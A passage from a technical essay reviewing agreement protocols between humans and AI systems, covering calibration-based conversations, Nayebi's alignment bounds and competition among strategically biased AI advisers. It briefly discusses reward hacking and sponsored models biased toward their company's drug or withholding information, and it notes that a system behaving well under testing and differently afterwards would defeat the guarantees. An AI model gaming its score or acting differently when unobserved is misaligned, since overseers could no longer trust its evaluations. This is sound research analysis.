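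If exactly one of the d outcomes can happen, as with the three injuries, the other factor of d is unnecessary too, although Collina and colleagues don't use this fact. On days when a calibrated party gives an outcome the probability p, the average squared error for that outcome is p(1 − p), which is at most p. The average of p over all days is the outcome's frequency, and the frequencies add up to 1. The average squared error, summed over the outcomes, is therefore at most 1 from the first calibrated reply onwards, and the parties need only about 1/(ε²δ) more rounds, however large d is.

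It is unclear whether the factor d is necessary for unrelated quantities. Collina and colleagues prove only upper bounds, and the comparison of agreement results in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (2025) lists no lower bounds from them.

### Naming only the treatment

Often the doctor needs the probabilities only to choose a treatment. In the version with action feedback, each party keeps its forecast private and announces only the best action under that forecast. Both parties know the available actions and use the same utility function U(a, y), which gives the value, between 0 and 1, of action a when the outcome is y.

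Collina and colleagues assume that U is linear in y, so the value of an action under an average of several forecasts is the average of its values under each. They also assume that U changes gradually with y, meaning that if the d predictions change by a total of s, the value of any action changes by at most Ls, for some constant L. Both assumptions hold when y lists the probabilities of d possible outcomes and the parties maximise expected utility.

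Suppose the choice is between a splint and a cast, with these values:

| Treatment | Sprain | Stable fracture | Unstable fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splint | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cast | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The model's first forecast is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). This makes a splint worth 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.86 and a cast worth 0.71, so the model recommends a splint. The doctor has pressed on the wrist, and her forecast is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). A cast is then worth 0.80 and a splint 0.52, so she recommends a cast. Given her recommendation, the model revises its forecast to (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), which makes a cast worth 0.69 and a splint 0.45, so it now recommends a cast too.

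The doctor and the model agree on the treatment, although the doctor thinks a stable fracture is most likely and the model assigns the highest probability to an unstable one. Their probabilities for the three injuries still differ by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, but their messages don't show this because they contain only the names of treatments. The agreement is therefore useful only for this decision. If the hospital also needed the probability of an unstable fracture, for example to decide whether to reserve an operating theatre, the doctor and the model would have to start again.

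The parties ε-agree if each, by its own forecast, values the other's action within ε of the best one, so they can ε-agree even when they name different actions. With ε = 0.1, a doctor who valued a cast at 0.72 and a splint at 0.70 would accept a splint.

### Utility as the measure of progress

Shengjia Zhao and coauthors introduced decision calibration in 2021. It requires forecasts to be unbiased on the days when they recommend a given action. Collina and colleagues add the other party's last action to the condition. A party is decision-conversation-calibrated if, for every round k in which it speaks, every quantity i and every pair of actions a and a′,

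| Σ (ŷₜ[i] − yₜ[i]) | ≤ f(number of days).

The sum is over the days t that reached round k and on which the other party had just named a and this party replied a′. Here ŷₜ[i] is the party's private forecast of quantity i, yₜ[i] is that quantity's actual value, and f is an allowance for error. With two treatments, each round has only four groups of days, however many injuries are possible.

As an example of what the condition achieves, suppose that on ten days the model recommends a splint and the doctor replies with a cast. Suppose also that her forecasts on those days average (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and are unbiased, so the patients have two sprains, six stable fractures and two unstable ones. Splints would have been worth 5.2 in total, and casts are worth 8.0. The gain is 2.8, or 0.28 per day, which is exactly the advantage she expected on average. Because U is linear, the total gain would be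 the same if her forecasts varied within the group, for example if she forecast (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) on half the days and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) on the others.

So when a calibrated party prefers its own action by more than ε, the average utility on those days really does rise by more than ε. While at least a fraction δ of the days is open, each round adds at least εδ to the average over all days. Utility can't exceed 1, so the parties need at most about 1/(εδ) rounds. (The formal statement, Theorem 5.2, has 1/(2εδ), but its proof counts each round's gain twice.)

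This bound has ε where the earlier one has ε² because disagreement is now measured in utility, and a disagreement of ε leads to a utility gain of at least ε. When the parties compare predictions, a gap of ε lowers the squared error by only ε². The new bound also doesn't depend on d, since utility stays between 0 and 1 however many outcomes are possible. With ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is about 100 rounds, though a gap of 0.1 in utility isn't directly comparable to a gap of 0.1 in probability.

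The proof has a gap because it assumes that the conversation continues only when the party who has just spoken expects its own action to be better by more than ε. Under the definition of ε-agreement, the conversation also continues if only the other party objects, and that party judges the new action by a forecast it made before the action was named. Suppose the doctor and the model both value a standard treatment at 0.50, but the model has a test result that makes a special treatment worth 0.51. The doctor hasn't seen the result and values the special treatment at 0.25. When the model names the special treatment, utility rises by only 0.01, but the doctor objects because of her old forecast and the conversation continues.

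A chain of such steps can break the bound, even for Bayesians. Suppose Alice knows the odd-numbered tosses of a fair coin and Bob knows the even-numbered ones. They can bet on whether the first k tosses contain an odd or an even number of heads, and a correct bet pays 0.5 + 0.001k. At first, Alice can be sure only of the bet on the first toss. When she names it, Bob learns that toss and can be sure of the bet on the first two, and so on. Each new bet has a 50% chance of winning, as far as the previous speaker can tell. With 100 tosses the conversation lasts about 100 rounds, although the bound would limit it to about 20 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5.

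The proof works if the parties instead stop as soon as the one whose turn it is predicts, from its updated forecast, that the other's last action is within ε of the best. Bob would then accept Alice's first bet, since it pays 0.501 and the best he can do is 0.502. Whenever the conversation continues, the speaker expects to gain more than ε by replacing the other's last action with its own, as the proof requires.

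### The algorithm behind the recommendations

Converse can't produce forecasts that meet this condition, because it must be given the day's group before it makes a forecast, and here the group depends on the action that the forecast recommends. Collina and colleagues instead use an algorithm that Georgy Noarov and coauthors published in 2023. Given a list of groups, it chooses each day's forecast so that, with high probability, the total error in every group stays on the order of √T over T days. The groups may overlap and may depend on the forecast. Computing each forecast takes time polynomial in d and the number of groups.

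As in Converse, the model uses the patient's records only for its opening recommendation, so the records affect the final choice only to the extent that the doctor takes that recommendation into account. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina and colleagues also let the parties exchange only actions, but they compare the results with rules that use both parties' evidence.

### More than two parties

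Suppose a radiologist, a surgeon and a model have to agree on the chance of a fracture. They speak in turn, and everyone hears every message. If each of n parties had to be calibrated relative to every other, there would be n(n − 1) conditions, or 90 for ten parties. Collina and colleagues reduce this to 2(n − 1), or 18, by requiring one party to be conversation-calibrated relative to each of the others, and the others to be calibrated only relative to that party.

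The model is the natural choice, since its designers can enforce the conditions with an algorithm. The conditions apply to one pair at a time, so the model's predictions must be right on average given the radiologist's last prediction, and right on average given the surgeon's. They don't have to be right on average given every combination of the two. The radiologist and the surgeon can ignore each other.

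The conversation ends when everyone's estimate is within ε/2 of the model's, which puts any two parties' estimates within ε of each other. With ε = 0.1, they could stop when the estimates are 0.50 for the model, 0.54 for the radiologist and 0.46 for the surgeon.

On every open day, at least one party differs from the model by ε/2 or more, though not necessarily the same one each day. The proof therefore uses the party that disagrees with the model most often, which accounts for at least 1/(n − 1) of these disagreements. That party's prediction improves on the model's last one, and the model's next prediction is at least as accurate as the party's. The gain is on the order of ε²δ/n, which is why the bound of 2n/(ε²δ) rounds has a factor of n (Theorem E.7).

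This bound is correct only if a round means a full pass in which everyone speaks once. The formal protocol counts each message as a round, but the proof compares two predictions by the model that are a full pass apart, then adds up the gains as if there were one for every message. The proof also gives 4n instead of 2n, but counting the disagreements both before and after each new prediction by the model brings this back to 2n. With three parties and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is 6,000 passes, or 18,000 messages.

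### How many days each extension takes

The conversations are fairly short in all these settings, but the number of days before the guarantees apply varies enormously. In this table, m is the number of actions, and the figures omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Days needed | Example with ε = δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One quantity, two parties | 1/(ε⁶δ³) | 1 billion |
| d quantities | d³/(ε⁶δ³) | 27 billion for three injuries |
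| Actions | L²d³m⁵/(ε²δ²) | 7 million for the splint and the cast |
| n parties | n⁶/(ε¹²δ⁶) | 7 × 10²⁰ for three parties |

Each of the d quantities adds its own loss from rounding and imperfect calibration, so each loss must be d times smaller to keep the total the same. The losses shrink as 1/T^(1/3) over T days, so this takes d³ times as many days.

Naming actions requires the fewest days in these examples, because there are few groups and nobody has to divide predictions into buckets. The average error then shrinks as 1/√T. Goel points out that a larger set of actions increases the number of days but not the number of rounds. With ten treatments instead of two, the 7 million days would become about 22 billion.

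The number of days needed for three parties is impractical even for automated systems. With three parties, each day belongs to several groups at once, one for the radiologist's last prediction and another for the surgeon's, so the model can't use Converse's separate forecasters. It uses the algorithm of Noarov and coauthors instead, and the errors add up over every combination of one of the model's buckets with one of another party's. With the paper's bucket widths, there are as many combinations as days, so each combination would contain one day on average and the guarantee would be empty. This problem doesn't appear in the paper's proof because the proof leaves out the sum over the model's own buckets. Setting everyone's bucket width to about 1/T^(1/6) fixes the proof and gives the same number of days as in the table.

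### From many days to one conversation

Aaronson's two Bayesians talk about a single question and have no record of earlier days. Collina and colleagues show that their theorems also cover this case if both parties share a correct prior.

The argument starts with a long series of days on which each case is drawn independently from the prior. Suppose the doctor is a Bayesian and has just announced 0.7. Then the probability of a fracture, given everything she has seen, is 0.7. If we discarded the actual outcome at that moment and drew a new one, with a 0.7 chance of a fracture, the records would have the same statistics. With outcomes redrawn this way, her prediction is the true average by construction, so her errors behave like the results of fair bets and mostly cancel out.

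A Bayesian therefore meets the calibration conditions no matter how the other party behaves. For actions, the total error in each group is on the order of √T. For predictions, the proof gives a distance to calibration on the order of T^(3/4). This is larger because neighbouring predictions must be pooled before their errors can cancel, and pooling adds error. In both cases the error per day goes to zero as the series gets longer.

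Two Bayesians who know the prior have nothing to learn from earlier days, so the length of their conversation has the same distribution every day. If at most a fraction δ of the conversations last longer than K rounds, the first one does so with probability at most δ. The later days are imaginary and do not affect the first, so the bound holds for a single conversation.

By Corollary 6.8, two Bayesians agree with probability 1 − δ after at most

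- 3d/(ε²δ) rounds if they exchange predictions of d quantities, and
- 3/(2εδ) + 1 rounds if they name actions.

With ε = δ = 0.1, these limits are 3,000 rounds for one quantity and 151 for actions. The first is three times Aaronson's bound because the proof reserves two thirds of δ for the chance that one of the parties is badly calibrated. That chance approaches zero as the imagined series gets longer, so the factor of three is unnecessary. Goel gives the bound as 1/(ε²δ).

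The bound for actions needs the repaired stopping rule, since the coin-toss example is a conversation between Bayesians. With that rule, a direct count gives 1/(εδ) + 1 rounds, or 101, so the constant in the corollary still holds despite the double counting in Theorem 5.2. With two treatments, each message is one bit, so 101 bits are enough. Aaronson's rounded protocol could take up to 24,000 bits at the same ε and δ, but it makes the parties' estimates close, not just their choices the same. Although their messages are shorter, the Bayesians must still calculate exact posteriors.

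Economists had already studied Bayesians who see only each other's actions, but they mostly asked whether the parties would eventually agree exactly. The bounds for actions and for several quantities are new because the number of rounds they give doesn't depend on how much the parties know. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina and colleagues later used the same step from many days to a single day to extend their accuracy results to Bayesians.

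## When priors, aims or honesty differ

Aaronson concluded that neither communication nor computation is a major barrier to agreement, then returned to the assumption that everyone starts from the same prior. Many everyday explanations of disagreement imply that this assumption is false. For example, people may read an ambiguous sentence differently or give the same evidence different weight. They then have no common prior in Aaronson's sense, because people with a common prior would agree on the probability of each reading and the weight of each piece of evidence.

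Suppose Alice initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a new drug works, and Bob thinks there is a 10 percent chance. Both read the only trial, whose result is ten times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. Alice's probability rises to 91 percent and Bob's to 53 percent. They now have the same evidence, so discussing it further can't bring them closer.

Aaronson also describes an argument, which he credits to Cowen and Hanson, that rational people should not differ in this way. Suppose Bob's scepticism comes from a job at a drug regulator. If he and Alice had the same prior before he took the job, then the job only gave him evidence that he can share with her. If their priors already differed, we can look for an earlier influence, such as a friend or a kindergarten teacher, and repeat the argument. Eventually, only their DNA is left to explain the difference. Bob should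 then ask how far to trust an opinion that he would not hold if he had different genes. Aaronson adds that, for all Bob knows, somebody switched his prior with another person's at birth.

This argument gives Bob a reason to doubt his prior but no replacement for it. If he and Alice average their starting probabilities, they begin at 30 percent, and the trial takes them to 81 percent. If they take the geometric mean of their odds, they begin at 25 percent and end at 77 percent. They would first have to agree on how to merge their priors, and Bayes' rule doesn't settle that. Treating Bob's genes as evidence, as the argument does, also requires a probability distribution over all the people he might have been, and nobody has ever held such a distribution.

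### Many agents and many objectives

Aran Nayebi tries to do without a common prior in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, the latest version of his 2025 paper. He considers N agents, some people and some AI systems, who must agree on M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective fⱼ gives each of D possible states a score between 0 and 1. A state might be a prompt and everything the AI system did in response. Every agent has its own prior over the states and its own evidence, which narrows the states down to one cell of its partition.

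The agents ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agree if, for every objective j and every two agents i and k,

Pr[ |Eᵢ(fⱼ) − Eₖ(fⱼ)| ≤ εⱼ ] > 1 − δⱼ,

where Eᵢ(fⱼ) is agent i's expectation of fⱼ, given its own prior and everything it has learned by the end of the conversation. With two agents, one objective and a common prior, this is essentially Aaronson's (ε,δ)-agreement. Nayebi also defines a prior distance ν. For two agents with one prior each, it is the difference between the probabilities they give a state, added up over all states.

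Agents with different priors can sometimes reason as if they had the same one. Suppose there are three states, a, b and c. Alice's prior is (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) and Bob's is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), so their prior distance is 0.8. Alice's evidence never distinguishes a from b, and Bob's never distinguishes b from c. Once they have their evidence, the only odds that matter are Alice's 2 to 1 for a over b and Bob's 3 to 1 for c over b. The prior (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) gives the same odds, so Alice and Bob can adopt it without changing their current estimates, and Aaronson's results then apply to them.

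Nayebi's algorithm looks for such a prior. The agents take turns announcing their expectations, and after each round a linear program checks whether a single distribution fits all the agents' current odds. If one does, they adopt it and continue with Aaronson's protocol for networks. Otherwise they keep making announcements, and each surprising one splits a cell in some agent's partition. A partition of D states can split at most D − 1 times. Nayebi allows on the order of N messages for each split, so the total for all N agents is on the order of N²D messages per objective.

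This count relies on the claim that while the agents disagree, one of them will soon hear a surprising announcement. The claim follows from Aumann's theorem if the agents have a common prior, but it can fail otherwise. After the drug trial, for example, Alice and Bob can repeat 91 percent and 53 percent forever without ruling out any state, and no single prior fits both numbers. The guarantee therefore seems to need an extra condition, for example that the agents' combined evidence always identifies the true state.

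### What the bounds come to

The table lists Nayebi's bounds. The last column applies them to three agents and five objectives, with ε = δ = 0.1, a million states per objective and ν = 0.5, ignoring constant factors.

| Protocols covered | Bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All protocols need at least | MN² log(1/ε) bits | 150 bits |
| "Smooth" protocols need at least | MN² (ν + log(1/ε)) bits | 170 bits |
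| Protocols that first build a common prior from gradual messages need at least | MN² (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits | 22.5 million bits |
| Nayebi's algorithm needs at most | MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages | 2.8 billion messages |

A protocol is smooth if the agents' beliefs are no further apart at the end than their priors were. Since ν is at most 1, smoothness hardly changes the bound. Messages are gradual if each bit changes the relative likelihood of any two states by at most a constant factor.

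Nayebi's claim that his upper and lower bounds match closely holds only for the protocols in the third row, and only for the term that contains D. In the example, nearly all of the 2.8 billion messages come from the other term. That term is larger than necessary, because Aaronson's network theorem has δε² in the denominator where Nayebi has δ²ε². Using Aaronson's denominator reduces the term to M²N⁵/(δε²), or about 6 million messages.

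A full exchange of evidence would take far less communication. An agent can name one of at most a million cells in 20 bits, so the three agents can share everything they know about all five objectives in 300 bits. They could then learn nothing more about the state from further messages. A bound proportional to D grows exponentially with the number of bits of evidence, whereas Aaronson's bounds do not.

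The bound of 22.5 million bits in the third row therefore applies to one way of reaching agreement. Nayebi proves it for partitions like those in the example with a, b and c, where any two agents' cells together identify the true state. If the agents named their cells, they would all know the state and agree on every objective, whatever their priors. The rule about gradual messages forbids this, because naming a cell completely rules out the states outside it.

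Even under that rule, the agents can describe their evidence in noisy bits, each correct with probability 3/4. Two agents with 20 bits of evidence each could send every bit 50 times. After a total of 2,000 bits, each would have the other's evidence right with probability above 90 percent. The bound in the third row is about 2 million bits for these agents, because it covers only agents who first bring their probabilities for the D states into agreement.

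The bound for all protocols doesn't measure how much communication different priors add, because Nayebi's proof in the first version of the paper uses a case where the agents share a prior. He gets the factor N² by adding up the bits that each pair of agents needs, but if everyone hears every message, a single bit can help many pairs.

Agents with a common prior can avoid the factor N². Before each message, they work out from the prior which agent's estimate is most likely to differ by more than ε/2 from that of Charlie, the listener without evidence in Aaronson's three-word protocol. That agent says whether its estimate is more than ε/2 above Charlie's, more than ε/2 below it, or neither. If some pair doesn't yet (ε,δ)-agree, the message raises the mean square of Charlie's estimate by at least δε²/8. The total rise is at most 1/4, so 2/(δε²) two-bit messages are enough for every pair to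 (ε,δ)-agree, however many agents there are. With ε = δ = 0.1, that is 4,000 bits. If the speaker has to send each message to every listener separately, the total grows in proportion to N, which is still slower than N².

### "All human values"

Nayebi concludes from the bound for all protocols that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, and that people should choose a small set of objectives to align AI systems with. He calls this a "No-Free-Lunch" principle. In follow-up work, he proposes such a set for corrigibility, which roughly means letting people correct an AI system or switch it off.

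The bound is linear in the number of objectives, M, so the cost becomes exponential only if M does, as in Nayebi's example of one objective for each state of the world. But he gives every objective its own states and evidence. If a million objectives all depended on the same million states, three agents could exchange their evidence once, in 60 bits, and agree on all of them. The bound would be about 30 million bits, because it treats the objectives as unrelated. Human values presumably partly overlap, since a fact about who gets hurt matters to many of them.

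Even for unrelated objectives, the bound is small for a computer. With one person, one AI system and ε = 0.001, the bound for a million objectives is about 40 million bits, or 5 megabytes. A person would find it exhausting to answer that many questions, which is a good reason to choose objectives carefully. But to show that all human values are intractable, Nayebi would also have to show that they form an exponentially long list of unrelated items, and his theorems assume nothing about what human values are like.

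He defends the idealised model by arguing that if alignment is hard for perfectly rational agents who cooperate, it can only be harder for real ones. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, a talk from June 2026, he made this his operating principle and added that we should avoid in practice whatever is inefficient in the ideal case. Although the agents in his model are a best case, the objectives are a worst case, because the lower bounds mean only that some functions and priors require this much communication.

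### Limited computation and rare events

For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi extends Aaronson's simulation, in which each party samples what the others might be thinking. The extended simulation takes time exponential in the number of states if the agents first have to find a common prior. In his numerical example, two agents with a common prior, one objective, and ε = δ = 1/2 need about 10 to the power 10¹³·²⁸ subroutine calls, a number with roughly 19 trillion digits.

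For the same ε and δ, Aaronson calculated a number with about 11,000 digits. The results differ because Nayebi's general formula for N agents allows 18,432 messages, while two agents need at most 16 in Aaronson's smoothed protocol. Each number is an upper bound for one procedure, so neither rules out a faster way for bounded agents to agree.

Nayebi also gives a lower bound on sampling. Suppose two agents' priors differ only in the probability they assign to one rare state, and the difference is ν. A protocol of this type then needs on the order of 1/ν samples before the first message, or about a billion if ν is one in a billion. He infers that reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score without doing what people wanted, is inevitable in large state spaces, because random testing will miss rare states with serious consequences.

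Nayebi sensibly recommends searching deliberately for the most dangerous situations instead of testing all situations equally. But the proposition is weak evidence about agreement, since the required number of samples rises as the priors get closer together. Two agents who differ by one part in a billion about a score between 0 and 1 already practically agree. The proposition also includes no AI system that exploits its score, so reward hacking is inevitable only if we further assume that such a system would find the states the testers missed.

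### What agreement on objectives leaves out

In Nayebi's definition, all the agents have the same function fⱼ and differ only in their beliefs about the state. An AI system that estimated perfectly how much harm an action would do but didn't care about harm would satisfy the definition. So would a group that agreed on a badly mistaken estimate. One could include people's preferences in the state, so that the agents have to learn what each person wants, but an agent could learn this and still not act on it. The definition does cover an important part of alignment, which is whether people and AI systems would judge the same behaviour alike.

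Nayebi compares his framework with earlier ones in a table and credits his with all ten listed capabilities. He credits *Tractable Agreement Protocols* with not needing a common prior and with allowing many agents, but not with handling several tasks. The last entry is questionable, because Collina and her coauthors prove a bound for parties who predict d quantities at once. Nayebi also describes their scheme as two-agent in his text, although his table marks it as working for many agents.

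He adds that his framework can include such protocols and provide lower bounds for them. But those bounds apply to Bayesians, who have to use all their evidence, and conversation calibration requires much less. If it rains on 40 percent of days and the chance never changes, two forecasters who always say 40 percent are conversation-calibrated and agree immediately without exchanging any information, so no lower bound above zero could hold for them.

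Calibration may not be possible for Nayebi's objectives, because no result comparable to an X-ray establishes how harmless an answer was. People can rate the answer, but then the parties are learning to predict the ratings rather than harmlessness itself.

### Advisers with aims of their own

The agreement theorems for Bayesians assume that everyone reports their true beliefs. Calibrated parties need only make predictions that are right on average. An adviser who cares which action the listener takes has a reason to do neither. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who consults several such advisers, all with different aims.

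The user, Alice, has to choose an action a, whose value to her, u(a, y), depends on an unknown state y. She has some evidence about y, and k AI systems have evidence of their own. The value of her action to the provider of system i is Uᵢ(a, y). Each provider first commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its system responds at every point in any conversation, for example by releasing a model with fixed weights. Alice learns all the rules, decides how to use the systems, talks to them and picks the action that looks best to her. The providers anticipate this and choose their rules strategically. Collina and colleagues ask how well Alice does in a Nash equilibrium, a set of rules where no provider can gain by changing only its own.

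They compare her result with what she would get from a single system whose provider wanted exactly what she wants. Their condition is that some weighted combination of the providers' utilities comes close to hers. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to at most 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

| Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε.

No single provider has to want what Alice wants. If ε is 1/2, every user meets the condition trivially, with c = 1/2 and all the weights at zero, so the condition is informative only when ε is small.

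One of their examples is a doctor who uses medical models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two equally common types of patient, and two drugs, X and Y. Each company's model has a utility function that gives good treatment the same value as the doctor's does, but adds 0.2 when she prescribes that company's drug.

| Patient and prescription | Doctor | X's model | Y's model |
|---|---|---|---|
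| Type 1, drug X | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Type 1, drug Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Type 2, drug X | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Type 2, drug Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Each model's values favor its own company's drug for every patient. But in every row, the doctor's value equals the average of the two models' values minus 0.1, so the condition holds with ε = 0.

Suppose only the models can tell the two types of patient apart, and neither reveals a patient's type. The doctor then has no reason to prefer either drug. If she always prescribes X, this is worth an average of 0.55 to her, 0.75 to X's model and 0.55 to Y's model. If Y's model revealed each patient's type, she would prescribe Y to half of the patients, and that model's average would rise to 0.70, so silence is not an equilibrium. Silence is better for X's model, but X's model can't stop Y's model from revealing the types. Once the doctor knows each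 patient's type, her own average rises to 0.60, the best she can do.

Suppose any provider could, by changing only its own rule, ensure that Alice takes the best action the combined evidence allows. In equilibrium no provider gains by doing so, so each values the equilibrium at least as much as the outcome where she takes that action. Any weighted combination of the providers' utilities is therefore also at least as high in equilibrium as in that outcome. One such combination is within ε of Alice's own utility, so the equilibrium is at most 2ε worse for her than her best outcome.

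Collina and colleagues prove three guarantees of this kind. Under the first, if a perfectly aligned system could lead Alice to her best action through conversation, she does about as well in every equilibrium as she would with that system.

They also consider a simpler user, who reports her honest estimate of each action's value in every round and then chooses by quantal response, a model of imperfect choice in which the probability of an action rises smoothly with its estimated value. A user who values two actions at 0.50 and 0.49 picks them about equally often, so a small error in her estimates hardly changes what she does, and she needs to learn only the approximate value of each action. A perfectly aligned system could teach her this if its evidence and hers overlap in a suitable way.

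The remaining guarantee requires no assumption about the evidence. Alice tests all the systems, works out how much each would help her on average, and then uses only the best one. Any provider could get her to pick its system by offering the rule that a perfectly aligned provider would choose, so the argument above applies again. This version is also the most realistic, because she doesn't have to interpret advice from several strategic advisers at once. According to Collina and colleagues, Hossain and coauthors showed in 2024 that finding the best response to several such advisers is computationally hard in the worst case.

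Economists already knew that competing advisers may reveal everything, but under narrower conditions. Ravindran and Cui's 2020 result for advisers with directly opposed interests requires the listener to have a different best action in every state. In a 2022 model by Gradwohl and coauthors, the listener also chooses one adviser, but each adviser must have some chance of being perfectly aligned with her.

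Collina and colleagues tested whether combinations of AI systems come closer to a person's values than single systems do. In one experiment, a language model with a hand-written prompt played the human and judged 1,000 scenarios from ETHICS, a dataset of moral questions. 100 versions of the prompt, rephrased by a language model, stood in for the AI systems. A second experiment compared 100 such versions with people's average film ratings, and a third compared language models' answers to opinion polls with those of real respondents. In all three, the best weighted combination was substantially closer to the human than any single AI system.

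The best combination is always at least as good as the best single system, because all the weight can go to that system. Only the size of the improvement is therefore informative. A good average fit would not be enough for the theorems, because their condition limits the largest error over all actions and states. The researchers also simulated a simple version of the game in which the user picks one system. Her equilibrium utility was always at least as high as the theory predicts, and sometimes much higher.

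These results relax the assumption of honesty but keep others that Nayebi tries to drop. Alice and the providers have a common prior, and she knows the providers' rules or can test them reliably. A provider can choose a rule that hides or blurs information, but it can't secretly depart from the rule. If a system behaved well during her tests and differently afterwards, the guarantees would not apply.

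The condition on the providers' aims can also fail because the providers share a bias. Competition helped the doctor because each company wanted to sell a different drug, so the biases cancelled out. If both models also added 0.2 whenever she prescribed any drug instead of physiotherapy, no weighting would remove that preference, and more drug companies in the market would not help. Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition might also hold if developers aim at the user's values and miss in random directions, because the errors would average out over many models. This requires the errors to be largely independent, but developers who use similar data and training methods may make many of the same mistakes.

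## Whether agreement makes predictions accurate

Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private and want to know the probability that the coins landed differently. Alice sees only her own coin, and Bob's is equally likely to match it or not, so she says 1/2. Bob says 1/2 for the same reason. They agree at once, and exchanging more estimates changes nothing. Yet if they told each other how their coins had landed, both would know the answer.

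Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, call this false consensus. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis knew in 1982 that it could happen. Calibration doesn't rule it out, because two people who always say 1/2 about these coins are conversation-calibrated.

The example doesn't depend on the coins being exactly fair. If Bob's coin lands heads 51 percent of the time, Alice will say 0.49 or 0.51, depending on her own coin. Her exact estimate reveals how her coin landed, so Bob can work out the answer. But their estimates are within 0.01 of each other before anyone speaks, so if they stop as soon as they approximately agree, neither learns the answer. In Aaronson's three-word protocol with ε = 0.1, both would say "medium" forever.

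Whether 1/2 is a bad answer in the example with fair coins depends on the standard. The lowest standard is that the agreed estimate should be at least as accurate as each party's first guess, which calibrated parties can achieve. A higher one is that it should be as accurate as the best rule in some chosen class that uses both parties' evidence, such as the best linear formula. The highest is information aggregation, where the parties reach the estimate they would hold if they pooled all their evidence. An estimate of 1/2 meets the lowest standard, and it matches the best linear formula because neither coin is correlated with the answer, so that formula is the constant 1/2. It doesn't achieve information aggregation, because its mean squared error is 1/4 and pooling would reduce this to zero.

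### Evidence with diminishing returns

In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Rafael Frongillo, Eric Neyman and Bo Waggoner looked for a condition that rules out false consensus between Bayesians. They require the parties' evidence to be substitutes, meaning that each piece is worth less to someone who already has the other. Suppose half of all patients have a fracture, and Alice and Bob each see the result of a different test. Each test is right 80 percent of the time, and the tests err independently.

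| Evidence | Mean squared error, two tests | Mean squared error, two coins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| One party's | 0.160 | 0.250 |
| Both parties' | 0.118 | 0 |

The first test lowers the error by 0.09 and the second by only 0.042, so the tests are substitutes. The coins are complements, because neither is useful without the other.

The formal condition, rectangle substitutes, must also hold in the middle of a conversation. Let S be any set of evidence that Alice might hold, and T any set that Bob might hold. Suppose it is public that her evidence is in S and his is in T. Write a and b for their estimates, c for the estimate of Charlie, the imaginary listener with no evidence of his own, and p for the pooled estimate. The condition is that, for every S and T,

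avg[(p − b)²] ≤ avg[(a − c)²].

The left side is how much Alice's evidence would lower Bob's mean squared error, and the right side is how much it would lower Charlie's. For the two coins, the left side is 1/4 and the right side is 0. The condition has to cover every S and T because a conversation can reveal the evidence that overlaps and leave only complements unshared. If Alice and Bob each had a test result as well as a coin, they might announce the results and then have only the coins left unshared.

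Theorem 3.1 applies to any conversation, whatever messages the parties send. If the condition holds and avg[(a − b)²]/4 is at most ε when they finish, then

avg[(p − a)²] ≤ 10ε^(1/3),

and the same is true of Bob.

The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into N intervals, none longer than 2/N. Write g for the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the two estimates. A boundary could happen to fall between two nearly equal estimates, but there is always a way to place the boundaries so that Alice's and Bob's estimates fall in different intervals with probability at most gN. Now imagine that somebody tells Bob which interval contains Alice's estimate. The mean squared distance from his estimate to the pooled one is the sum of two parts:

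- The mean squared change in his estimate when he hears the interval. This is small, on the order of gN, because he could nearly always have guessed that her interval was the same as his.
- The mean squared distance that remains after he has heard it. Once the interval is public, Charlie's estimate is within 2/N of Alice's, so the right side of the substitutes condition is at most 4/N². The left side, which is this remaining distance, can't be larger.

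More intervals make the second part smaller but the first part larger. The best compromise is an N near 1/g^(1/3), which makes both parts on the order of g^(2/3), or ε^(1/3).

The cube root makes the guarantee weak at ordinary precision. The mean squared distance to the pooled estimate cannot exceed 1/4, so the theorem is informative only if ε is below 1/64,000, a typical gap of less than 0.008. To guarantee that both parties are typically within 0.1 of the pooled estimate, they must agree to within about 0.00006. The three-word protocol could take a trillion messages to reach that level of agreement, according to the bound that Frongillo and his coauthors use.

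They note that the number of bits needs to grow only as log(1/ε) under a better protocol, which follows directly from their condition. Alice says which tenth of the range contains her estimate, using 4 bits. Her estimate and Charlie's are now in the same tenth, so avg[(a − c)²] is at most 0.0025, and by the condition Bob's estimate is typically within 0.05 of the pooled one. Bob then says which tenth contains his estimate, after which Alice's estimate is also typically within 0.05 of the pooled one. These eight bits are enough however much evidence the parties have. The theorem is therefore most useful for conversations that nobody designed to be accurate. It also implies that parties with substitutable evidence who have come very close to agreement will stay close however much longer they talk, which isn't true in general.

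If the condition fails by at most δ on average, the bound on the mean squared distance increases by δ. In the coin example, δ is 1/4, so the bound gives no useful information.

### Counting evidence in bits

Kong and Schoenebeck reach a similar conclusion with a shorter proof. They measure the value of evidence by mutual information, the average amount, in bits, that the evidence reduces uncertainty about the outcome. A yes-or-no question with even odds has one bit of uncertainty. Each coin alone is worth 0 bits, and the two together are worth 1.

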